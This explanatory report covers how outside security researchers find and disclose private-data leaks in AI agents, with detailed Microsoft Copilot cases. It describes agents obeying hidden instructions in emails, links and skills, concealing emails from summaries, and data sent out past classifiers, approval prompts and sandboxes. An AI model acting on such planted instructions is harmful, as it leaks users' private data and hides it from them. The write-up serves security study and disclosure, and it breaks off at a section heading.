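# How Outside Security Researchers Test AI Agents That Handle Private Data

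## How AI agents leak private data and how outsiders report it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts so that it can read data and take actions for a user. People connect agents to their email, calendars, files and workplace chats, which hold much of their most private information. The companies that build agents test them, but outside researchers, who are neither employees nor contractors of the company that runs the system, have found many of the known privacy failures. Most of these researchers report through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the company privately before publishing. The software industry developed this practice for programs that customers installed on their own machines, and it only partly fits agents.

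The manager of a small firm might connect an assistant to her inbox and ask it every morning to summarise the new messages and draft replies. To do that, it has to read whatever arrives, including invoices, a letter from her doctor, password resets and one colleague's complaint about another. It can also search the firm's shared files, open web pages and send mail in her name. She reads the summary but rarely looks at the steps that produced it.

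### Why a model follows instructions in the text it reads

The assistant's software gives the model a single text containing the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and the emails. The model processes this text as a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what should come next. Nothing in that process reliably marks the manager's request as an instruction to follow and the emails as information to read. If a stranger's email tells the assistant to look something up and send it on, the model may do so. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. The attacker can do this with only the manager's email address and no access to the assistant.

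In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who signs without a surname, says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison misleads people. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the data, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, so there may never be an equally thorough fix for prompt injection. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf.

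Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to give priority to the user's instructions, marking outside text as untrusted, or running a second program that looks for attacks. A filter for known phrases offers limited protection because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Willison scorns products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which he considers a failing grade in web security, where the attacker can try again.

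The more dependable safeguards are ordinary code, outside the model, that limits what the agent can do. David C passes on a simple rule that while an agent processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The manager's assistant would then be unable to search files or send mail whenever it read a message from a stranger. That would be safe, but it would prevent the assistant from doing much of what she wanted it for.

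### The lethal trifecta

For hidden instructions to cause a leak, an agent needs access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta."

The manager's assistant has access to private data by design, since its job is to read private mail. Untrusted content is any text or image that an outsider can put in front of the model. An inbox is very exposed to it because almost anyone can send it email. Outsiders can also reach the model through shared documents, web pages, and customer support tickets, which many companies create automatically from incoming email.

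Exfiltration is the security term for moving private data out of a system to someone who should not have it. Email is the obvious route, but any request to an outside server can carry data, including the request a program makes to load an image in an answer. If the data leaves through an image request, the victim needs to do nothing beyond normal use, and researchers call this a zero-click attack. If the agent can only show a link that the victim has to click, the attack is one-click.

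Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a January 2026 case involving a flaw in Superhuman, an email program with a built-in AI assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, hidden instructions in one message caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal and medical, to an online form that the attacker controlled. As a safeguard, Superhuman limited the sites from which the program could load images, but the list of allowed sites included a Google address that also hosts Google's public forms. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

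Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft, and vendors usually remove the third, the ability to send data out. By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen affected products, from ChatGPT in 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose flaw became known as EchoLeak. The vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the route used to send the data out. After such a fix, the assistant may still follow a stranger's instructions, but it can't send the data by that route.

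It can still do damage inside the mailbox. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario much like the manager's morning routine. A fake marketing email instructs the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Data theft can be concealed in the same way, which is one reason victims have difficulty discovering these failures themselves. The agent's log of its actions might reveal the attack, but such logs are long and hardly anyone reads them.

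### Three kinds of privacy failure

An attack by hidden instructions is the failure most peculiar to agents. Private data also escapes from them in two other ways.

One is an ordinary security mistake in the systems around the agent. The assistant's maker has to store the manager's conversations and the credentials for her mailbox. If the company leaves that database open to the internet, or protects it with a guessable password, a stranger can copy everything without sending the model a message, even if the model is working correctly.

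The other kind of leak involves no attacker. For example, the assistant might draft a reply to a client and include a detail from the doctor's letter because it seemed relevant, or post a summary in a channel the whole office can read. This kind also includes mishandling by the company, such as keeping or sharing conversations in ways the manager had no reason to expect.

A real case can combine prompt injection with an ordinary security mistake. In 2025 the security firm Noma reported a flaw in Agentforce, the agent platform of the business software company Salesforce. According to Willison, the hidden instructions came in through a web form for sales enquiries. The data could leave because Salesforce had kept a domain on its trusted list after the registration lapsed, a mistake that better language models would not have fixed. Noma's researchers bought the domain and received the customer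 data there.

The distinction matters for reporting because many channels accept only some kinds of failure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that their scopes and terms conflict. The paper uses "vulnerability" for the conditions behind a security threat, "incident" for an event that has already done harm, and "flaw" for the widest class, whether or not anyone acted maliciously or any harm has occurred. The assistant that quotes the doctor's letter to a client clearly has a flaw, but a security team that handles only vulnerabilities may send the report elsewhere. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an alternative view, close to how the manager would see it, in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whatever it exploited.

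### Who the outside researchers are

Individual researchers have found some of the best-known flaws. Johann Rehberger published a report on AI tools every day in August 2025. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that Anthropic's Claude could leak a user's name, home city and employer to a hostile website. Some researchers work for money, which companies offer through bug bounties, programmes that pay for reports within published rules. Public credit is another reward, and CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?* describes its value to people building a career. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* dates the slogan "No More Free Bugs" to 2009, when three well-known researchers were still objecting to working unpaid for software makers. One of them, Charlie Miller, had already described selling a single flaw for $50,000, so a vendor that pays nothing competes with buyers who pay well.

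Firms that sell security products or services also run research teams. PromptArmor, Zenity and Noma have all published reports of leaks in other companies' agents. A striking discovery advertises both the firm's skill and the danger it sells protection against. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt the finding, since the agent's vendor can usually reproduce it, but it is a reason to read the firm's description of the leak carefully. According to Duo, activists were already accusing security companies of scare tactics in 2001.

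Academics need publishable results that hold for more than one product, so they tend to test many systems in the same way. Companies have not always listened to them. Piao and colleagues recall that an earlier academic team reported one weakness to several makers of commercial language systems but received little response, and most of the makers did not fix the weakness at the time.

Competitors also look for flaws in their rivals' agents. Brave, which makes a web browser, published hidden-instruction attacks on Comet, the AI browser of its rival Perplexity, and on another called Fellou. Brave knows browsers well but also gains if its rivals look unsafe, and both facts matter when reading its reports. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software from any company, is in a similar position when it reports on Microsoft and Apple.

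Contest entrants attack systems by invitation, for prizes and a place in the rankings. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe drew 464 participants with a prize pool of $40,000. They attacked 13 models, most of them leading models of late 2025, and every model was vulnerable to some of the attacks. The inboxes and shops were simulations, so no real person's data was at risk. Researchers who test live products risk lawsuits and account bans unless the company offers a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against good-faith researchers.

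### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Suppose a researcher sets up a test mailbox with the same assistant that the manager uses, sends it an email with hidden instructions, and sees data from the mailbox arrive on her own server. Under coordinated disclosure, she reports the leak privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes the report on.

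The first obstacle to reporting a leak can be finding where to send the report. Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96, or 36%, had no reporting channel. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic provide.

In the next step, triage, the vendor's staff try to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a security flaw and pass it to the engineers responsible. For an AI product, they need to know which model and version the researcher used and how the researcher reached it, because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, according to Longpre and colleagues. Many reports go no further than triage. When a vendor declines to fix a bug, Project Zero publishes the details at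 once, on the grounds that a bug that is not a security problem needs no secrecy (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025).

If the vendor accepts the report, it rates the flaw's severity, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS gives a score from 0 to 10 based on fixed questions, such as whether the attacker can work over a network, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much confidential data the flaw exposes. A score of 9 or more counts as critical. CVSS suits conventional software better than agents. For example, an attack on an agent might work one time in ten, but the vendor can only rate attack complexity as "low" or "high". The score also leaves out how likely someone else is to find the flaw.

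The vendor then writes, tests and releases a fix, sometimes with the researcher's help. Project Zero reports several occasions on which the first patch was incomplete or introduced a new flaw, so it helps if the researcher checks the patch. Around this time the flaw usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which is public and made up of a year and a number. MITRE, a US non-profit, created the system in 1999 because different databases were listing the same flaws under different names. Many vendors can now assign CVEs to flaws in their own products.

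In the last step, the vendor issues a notice and the researcher publishes a fuller account, ideally on the same day. The published details let defenders check the fix and let other researchers look for the same mistake elsewhere.

### The 90-day deadline and the dispute behind it

The weakness of coordinated disclosure is that a vendor that controls the timing can take as long as it likes. Supporters of full disclosure argued that researchers should publish everything immediately, so that users could protect themselves and vendors would feel some pressure. The Full Disclosure mailing list started in 2002. Others looked for a compromise. In 2000, a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy proposed giving vendors five working days to answer a report, with no fixed date for the repair as long as they kept talking to the researcher.

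The quarrel peaked in 2010, when the Google engineer Tavis Ormandy published a serious Windows flaw four days after telling Microsoft about it. That July, Google complained in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) that vendors were using the phrase "responsible disclosure" to delay repairs, sometimes for years, and suggested a limit of 60 days for fixing critical flaws. The same month, in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Microsoft dropped the loaded word "responsible" but kept most of the substance. It still wanted details kept private until the vendor had a tested fix, unless attacks were already under way.

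The argument about manners rested on a factual disagreement. Microsoft held that an attack becomes much more likely once a bug's details are public. Google replied that attackers often know the details already, because they use the same tools as researchers and find the same bugs. If Google was right, keeping the details secret mostly protects the vendor.

Project Zero started in 2014 with a 90-day deadline that was not based on a calculation. Its members had tried letting vendors set the timing for more than a decade, and many fixes had taken over six months. When Google (2015) extended the rule to the rest of the company, it called 90 days a "middle-of-the-road" choice, between the 45 days of the CERT Coordination Center and the 120 of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports flaws. Google had just published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to patch it. Chris Betz,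 who ran Microsoft's response team, objected in Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy* that publishing exploit details raised the danger for millions of customers. Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch.

The record since then suggests that deadlines lead vendors to fix flaws faster. By July 2025, Project Zero counted 2,131 flaws reported under its 90-day rule, of which it had published only 95 without a patch. These figures compare well with the decade before, though they come from the team that set the rule and measure how fast vendors worked rather than how many users escaped harm.

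The 90-day deadline is being shortened. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced in November that Project Zero will publish flaws after 60 days starting in February 2027 and after 30 days starting in January 2028. She argues that language models have made flaws much easier to find, so someone else is now far more likely to discover the same flaw during the waiting period. The schedule is gradual because vendors warned that an immediate cut would leave users exposed and that some companies would stop trying to meet the deadline. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's own window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. The new limits apply to flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, so they set no deadline for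 Anthropic when an outsider reports a leak in Claude.

### What changes when the vendor hosts the agent

Most agents run on the vendor's computers, and users reach them through a browser or an app. The vendor can repair these agents with a server-side fix, which changes its own machines and requires users to install nothing. Such a fix can protect every user at once, whereas with conventional software, attackers can study a patch and target people who haven't installed it yet.

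Outsiders, however, cannot inspect it. They can only try the attack again, and a model may respond differently to the same text from one run to the next. If an attack that once worked now fails, the vendor may have fixed the flaw, or the failure may be chance. For the same reason, a vendor who tries the attack twice during triage and cannot reproduce it has not shown that the report is wrong. Careful researchers therefore record how many times they tried the attack and how many times it worked, and they vary the wording before concluding that a flaw is fixed. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero has always found it hard to decide whether a bug is fixed in code that vendors do not ship to users. Under the new policy, the publication date no longer depends on that decision.

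Anthropic had restricted the tool Claude uses to open web pages, so that a hostile page could not make Claude assemble an address containing private data. Ayush Paul found that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened, which could leak data. Anthropic removed that ability, and outsiders can observe the change. Willison reports that Anthropic declined to pay Paul a bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check when it knew or whether anyone else had used the flaw before the fix.

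The flaw may also lie in the model, where there is no faulty line of code to correct. Piao and colleagues consider it an open question whether vendors can "patch" a model at all. More training can make an attack less likely to succeed, but that falls short of a repair. Some vendors leave customers to protect themselves. When Zenity showed that a support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor leak a developer's secret keys, the vendor called it a known issue and advised people to connect only to trusted sources.

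*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that failures may carry over from one model or system to another, in which case several companies have a part in fixing them. No central office routes AI reports, so the finder has to write to each company separately and hope that none publishes before the others are ready.

Publishing an unfixed flaw is probably more dangerous for AI agents than for the software Project Zero had in mind when it defended disclosure deadlines. Project Zero has long maintained that publication helps attackers little, because turning a typical report into a working attack takes skill and substantial further work. But hidden instructions are often plain sentences that a reader could copy in a minute. On the other hand, a vendor that only has to block one route for leaking data, on its own servers, can hardly claim to need three months.

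## Microsoft Copilot: six disclosures in eighteen months

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security firms published six accounts of private data leaking through Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Microsoft fixed the flaws described in at least five of them. Because all six concern related products from one company, they give some evidence on whether repairing each reported flaw also makes a vendor harder to attack.

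Microsoft uses the name Copilot for a consumer assistant and a workplace one. Users of the consumer version, Copilot Personal, can connect it to their Gmail, Google Drive or OneDrive accounts. The workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, answers an employee's questions using her mailbox, files and Teams chats, as well as the company's internal sites, so a leak can expose almost anything she has permission to open.

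Researchers found other Copilot leaks in the same period. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a chain of flaws in both assistants that Johann Rehberger presented at the DEF CON hacking conference. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that a malicious document could let an attacker converse live with a victim's Copilot, reading each answer before choosing the next question. Microsoft also had to fix a fault, involving no attacker, that let Copilot summarise emails marked confidential.

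### EchoLeak, June 2025

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with one email and needed no click. Ravia was the head of Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security.

The attack relied on retrieval-augmented generation, the method Copilot uses to answer questions. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches her mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages and passes them to the model with the question. A stranger's email is part of the mailbox, so Copilot may retrieve it along with the company's own documents. Aim's email touched on many office topics to make that more likely. It contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive material available and add it to the address of an image. When the employee's browser tried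 to load the image, the request carried the data to Aim's server. Anything Copilot had gathered for the conversation was at risk, including earlier chat messages, emails, files and Teams history.

Aim got past four of Microsoft's safeguards. The first was a classifier, a program trained to recognise hidden instructions and stop an email before the model saw it. It let Aim's email through because the email read like a message to a human colleague, and ordinary office email is full of instructions. The second was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link. The third was a list of sites from which the browser could load images. That list included many of Microsoft's own services, and one of them, belonging to Teams, would fetch an outside address at anyone's request. The data therefore left through Microsoft's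 own infrastructure, much as it had left Superhuman through an address belonging to Google. The fourth was Copilot's normal practice of citing the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the victim, but Copilot followed an instruction in the email not to mention the email.

Ravia calls EchoLeak, the earliest of the six disclosures, the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. Zenity Labs countered, in a response titled *EchoLeak*, that the attack path had been public for almost a year and that the same techniques still worked. Both firms sell protection for AI agents and gain from being first.

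Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). *EchoLeak*, a later case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), says that Microsoft began repairs in early spring and deployed a server-side fix in May. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June.

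### Reprompt, January 2026

Varonis, a data security company, found a way into Copilot Personal that did not depend on email. Copilot accepted a prompt in a web address and ran it when the page loaded. An attacker could send someone such a link, and one click would run the attacker's instructions in the victim's signed-in session. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so a careful user had little reason to suspect it.

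EchoLeak delivered the attacker's words to the model in an email, while Reprompt put them where the user's own request normally goes. Training a model to trust the user more than the text it retrieves doesn't protect against Reprompt, because the software presents the attacker's words as the user's.

Copilot had a guardrail against leaking data in response to such a prompt, but Varonis says its researchers got past it by asking twice. Varonis's account, which the industry body Cloud Security Alliance republished, adds that the attacker kept control after the victim closed the chat. The attacker's server sent further instructions once the session was running and collected the victim's personal data. A security team that examined the link would have seen only the first instruction.

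The dates for Reprompt are less well supported than those for the other cases. According to the website uinat.pages.dev, Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026. The site lists 1 February as the publication date, which conflicts with other accounts that Varonis published in January.

### The Copilot Cowork file leak, May 2026

Copilot Cowork is an agent in Microsoft 365 that carries out longer tasks with the user's own permissions. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack through a skill, a file of reusable instructions that people often find online and upload to an agent. Five of the skill's 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of her week, Cowork followed the skill, collected download links for her recent files, and posted a Teams message to her with the links hidden in image addresses.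 When she opened the message, her computer requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker. Anyone with a link could download the file without signing in. The user had to install the skill and open the message, but she did not have to click a suspicious link.

The human approval safeguard failed. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. But it did not ask when the recipient was the user, and users had no setting to change this. The exemption was risky because displaying a message can itself send data out. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) used the case as an example of what he considers the biggest challenge in designing agents, which is preventing them from giving attackers a way to get data out.

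PromptArmor ran the attack five times and it worked every time. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since an attack that works 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about once in twenty. With Claude Opus 4.7, the most advanced model PromptArmor tried, Cowork searched more thoroughly for recent documents and leaked more of them than when Microsoft's software chose the model automatically.

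PromptArmor treated the leak as a design risk rather than a bug, and published it so that users would know what risk they were accepting. The design-risk argument is persuasive for an agent with access to a whole company's mail and files, but less so for the exemption from approval, which is a specific rule that Microsoft could change. PromptArmor reported no fix but suggested that administrators block file downloads, a setting that also stops staff from printing files or opening them in Word and Excel.

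PromptArmor did report another Cowork flaw privately, on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August, 56 days later. Cowork runs code in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have no access to untrusted sites. *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes how code hidden in a skill bypassed this restriction, took commands from an outside server and sent back the results, including emails and SharePoint files. The code kept running in the background even after the user pressed the stop button.

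### SearchLeak, June 2026, and the dispute over its severity

In *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026), Varonis returned to prompts hidden in links, this time targeting the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. One click exposed emails, meeting details, company files and the one-time codes people receive when signing in to other services. Those codes are especially valuable because they may let an attacker break into further accounts.

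SearchLeak combined the link weakness with two older kinds of web flaw. Microsoft's software should have removed dangerous formatting from Copilot's answer before the browser acted on it, but the browser sometimes acted first, a timing error called a race condition. The browser then sent a request to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which contacted the attacker's server on the browser's behalf. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that the victim did not have to type anything.

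SearchLeak received conflicting severity ratings. Microsoft's own record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-42824*, lists its severity as "Critical" but its CVSS base score as 6.5 (medium). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that Microsoft counted the victim's click as a mitigating factor, whereas the national database assessed the flaw as needing no action by the victim.

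The scoring formula turns that single answer into the whole difference. For a flaw of this type, the score is the sum of an impact value and an exploitability value, rounded up to one decimal place. Complete exposure of confidential data, with no other damage, has an impact of 3.60. Exploitability is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *u*

where the three middle factors stand for an attack over the network, low complexity and no need for an account. The last factor, *u*, is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not. Exploitability is therefore 2.84 or 3.89, and the totals of 6.43 and 7.48 round up to 6.5 and 7.5.

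Microsoft's answer seems correct under the rules, since the victim does have to click. But the formula treats clicking a genuine microsoft.com link the same as a far less likely step, such as installing a program from a stranger. It also adds points for altering data or shutting systems down, so a flaw that only exposes data cannot score above 8.6, just short of the critical range, however much it exposes. Microsoft's record also calls the flaw "Critical", the word Varonis quoted, but that rating comes from a separate scale of Microsoft's own. For an assistant that can read a whole mailbox, that rating is probably a better guide to the danger than either number.

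It is unclear when Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier on 30 April and published the record on 4 June, with an official fix listed. Companies sometimes reserve identifiers in batches, so the April date only roughly indicates when Microsoft received the report.

### CoSnitch, August 2026

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) is again about Copilot Personal, and the researchers learned part of the attack from Copilot itself. They asked it why a link could not run a prompt without the user's agreement, then followed up on each explanation. One answer described an undocumented setting and the protections Microsoft had added to disable it. When the researchers put the setting in a link, the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded.

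Outside researchers cannot read Copilot's source code, so a model's description of how it works gives them information they would normally lack. But models also make up such details, so the answer became evidence only after the researchers tested it.

The attack bypassed Microsoft's safeguard requiring users to submit a prompt themselves. After the victim clicked the link once, Copilot could search their connected accounts, including Gmail, Google Drive, OneDrive and the calendar. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. The attacker's instructions made Copilot leak the data by putting the stolen text into a web address and requesting that page with its tool for opening web pages. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool to prevent this kind of leak.

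Varonis also found that a hostile web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory, the notes it carries from one conversation to the next. The user only had to ask Copilot to summarize the page. The instructions stayed in memory, even after a password change, until the user deleted them by hand.

Varonis had reported all this in December 2025. Microsoft patched the flaw and disclosed it on 18 August 2026, according to the United Nations University (UNU). TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the severity score as 8.8 and speculates that Microsoft instructed Copilot to stop explaining its guardrails. That alone would have been a poor repair, because anyone who already knew of the setting could still have used it. The fix was server-side, so outsiders cannot tell what Microsoft changed.

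### ReLeak, December 2026

The network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's research department became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich announced in *ReLeak* (2026) that the lab had found three more zero-click ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. As with EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send an email, and the attack worked when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about her work, even if she had not opened the email. According to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), she did not have to approve any permissions either.

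Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the three routes:

- Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image. When the employee's browser loaded the image, Bing fetched it from the attacker's server and passed the data along.
- Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with data in it. Microsoft's background software later processed the file and sent the data out.
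- Copilot ran code that contacted an outside server directly. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 8.6.

The safeguard against hidden instructions failed in all three cases. In the third, the sandbox in which Copilot runs code also failed. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft's documentation had described the sandbox as blocking outbound traffic. Lahav and PromptArmor had already published escapes from Copilot sandboxes, so three teams had found ways out within a few months. Whether the escapes had a common cause is unknown.

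Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Faisal reports that Microsoft had patched all three flaws on its own servers and told customers in its advisory that they did not need to do anything. Microsoft's reported response did not address Cato's criticism.

### How long the fixes took

Several of the reports give only a month, and Cato gives a range of dates for its three reports without saying when it reported each flaw. The table therefore shows the shortest and longest delays that the published dates allow.

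| Disclosure | Reported | Fixed | Published | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 90 to 150 |
| Reprompt | August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | January 2026 | 135 to 165 |
| Copilot Cowork file leak | No date given | No fix reported | May 2026 | Unknown |
| SearchLeak | Unknown | By 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Unknown |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 |
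| ReLeak: code | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 28 to 50 |
| ReLeak: saved files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 83 to 105 |
| ReLeak: images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 87 to 109 |

The repairs for Reprompt and CoSnitch clearly took longer than the 90 days that Project Zero allows, and the repair for EchoLeak probably did too. Two of the ReLeak repairs took about 90 days, so they would miss Project Zero's upcoming 60-day limit, but the repair to the code sandbox would meet it.

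Aim, Varonis and Cato all waited for Microsoft to fix the flaws before publishing. If Varonis had followed Project Zero's rule with CoSnitch, it would have published in March 2026, when the attack still worked. Varonis thanked Microsoft for its collaboration and did not explain the wait, but a firm that expects to report more flaws to the same vendor has an obvious reason to be patient.

Waiting increased the risk in this case. When Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, it already had the CoSnitch report, which showed another way to run a prompt from a link. Varonis then published Reprompt, which drew attention to links that carry prompts, and CoSnitch stayed open for another seven months. Nobody has shown that an attacker found CoSnitch this way, but publishing a similar flaw makes it likelier that someone else will find the open one.

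Microsoft can work faster. It took less than two months to close each of the sandbox escapes that Cato and PromptArmor reported. Outsiders can't see the reasons for the difference. Fixing a hole in a sandbox may be easier than changing how Copilot handles links, which other software may rely on. Microsoft may also have given CoSnitch a lower priority because it affected the consumer product and required a click.

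### Why the same flaw keeps coming back

When a researcher reports a leak, the vendor can repair it and also look for others like it. The dates in the table are only about the repair. ReLeak is a better test of the wider search because much the same team attacked the same product from the same starting point, an email from a stranger. They did so more than a year after giving Microsoft a detailed account of how such an attack works.

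Microsoft did not do well on this test. The classifier meant to catch hidden instructions failed against EchoLeak and again against all three ReLeak attacks. The ways of sending data out were also only partly new. Copilot had gained or extended its ability to save files and run code, but EchoLeak had already used an image to send data out through a Microsoft service. The list of trusted image sites that Aim published in 2025 included Bing. Varonis then sent data out through Bing in SearchLeak, and Cato reported another leak through Bing within about eleven weeks of Microsoft recording the SearchLeak fix. The two attacks may have used different functions of Bing, but a general rule against Microsoft's own services fetching addresses specified in a stranger's email would have covered both, as well as EchoLeak's Teams route.

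The three attacks Varonis found, Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, all began with a prompt inside a link to Microsoft's own site. Microsoft dealt with them one at a time, over more than seven months, in two products.

Cato's verdict calls for caution, and not only because the company has a commercial interest. The number of flaws found depends on how hard people looked as well as how weak the product was, and the team knew Copilot unusually well by 2026. Copilot had also grown, so there was more to attack. It would help to know how many weeks each search took and how many attempts failed. If EchoLeak took two weeks to find and ReLeak took six months, Microsoft's defences would have improved a great deal even though the number of published flaws went up.

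The classifier's repeated failure is harder to explain away, because it does not depend on how many features Microsoft added. It is also what we would expect if David C's argument is right, and it means that any new ability might give attackers a way to get data out. Microsoft could apply a milder version of his rule on privileges. While processing an outsider's email, Copilot could still answer the employee's question, but it would be blocked from loading images, writing links into files or running code with network access.

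### What "no known exploitation" can establish

The public accounts of these cases tend to include some assurance that no attacker had used the flaw, but the assurances differ in strength. Ravia writes that Microsoft "confirmed that no customers were affected" by EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's position was that it had no evidence of exploitation. This is a weaker claim, because an attack could have gone undetected, but readers can easily mistake it for the stronger one.

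The value of the weaker statement depends on how likely the searchers were to notice an attack. Suppose there was a 10% chance that someone had exploited a flaw before it was fixed. If the searchers would have noticed nine attacks out of ten, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If they would have noticed only one in ten, finding nothing lowers it only to about 9%.

CoSnitch appears to be close to the second case, at least for anyone outside Microsoft. Varonis says it saw no evidence of exploitation. But it also says, in the same article, that the outgoing request looks identical to the requests Copilot makes whenever it summarises a web page, and that planting an instruction in Copilot's memory leaves no log entry that security software would flag. Its failure to find victims is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

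Official databases provide less evidence about whether SearchLeak was exploited than they seem to. Microsoft's record lists exploitation as "No", and the entry from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reproduced on the database page *CVE-2026-42824*, lists it as "none". CISA has no general view of what happens inside Copilot, so the two entries should not count as independent findings. The same page gives an estimated 0.5% probability of exploitation, from a statistical model that forecasts attacks over the following 30 days. That forecast is useful for software that customers have yet to patch, but Microsoft had already repaired this flaw on its own servers, so the relevant risk was exploitation before the repair.

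Only Microsoft could make a thorough check. It runs Copilot, and for several of these attacks it also runs the service that passed the data on, so its logs might show Bing or Teams fetching addresses containing long strings of private text. The quality of the check would depend on how long Microsoft keeps those logs, whether they include full addresses, and whether its staff looked back to the day the weakness first appeared or only to the day of the report. An attacker can also encode the stolen text so that it does not look like an email. Outsiders cannot judge the search from a bare "No", but a short account of it would let them do so without exposing any customer's data.

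Customers may have some evidence too. The hostile emails behind EchoLeak and ReLeak arrived in ordinary mailboxes and may still be there unless someone deleted them, so a company that knew what to look for could search its old mail. The published accounts would help, although an attacker is unlikely to reuse the researchers' wording. Cowork shows the user a list of the agent's actions, but PromptArmor found that the list did not show the content of the malicious message, even when the user clicked on the entry. Home users of Copilot Personal have less evidence. If someone planted an instruction in their Copilot's memory, the only record Varonis could identify is in the memory settings, which most users never check.

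## ChatGPT's research agent: a leak on the company's own servers

In EchoLeak, the employee's own browser sent out the stolen data, so a company that recorded its staff's web traffic had some chance of noticing. In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Radware found a leak in ChatGPT that they called ShadowLeak. The data left from servers belonging to OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, so the affected company had no such chance. Radware later found a way around OpenAI's fix, and another security firm, Tenable, published more flaws. Meanwhile, OpenAI was building automated attackers to find such weaknesses first.

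### What one email could do

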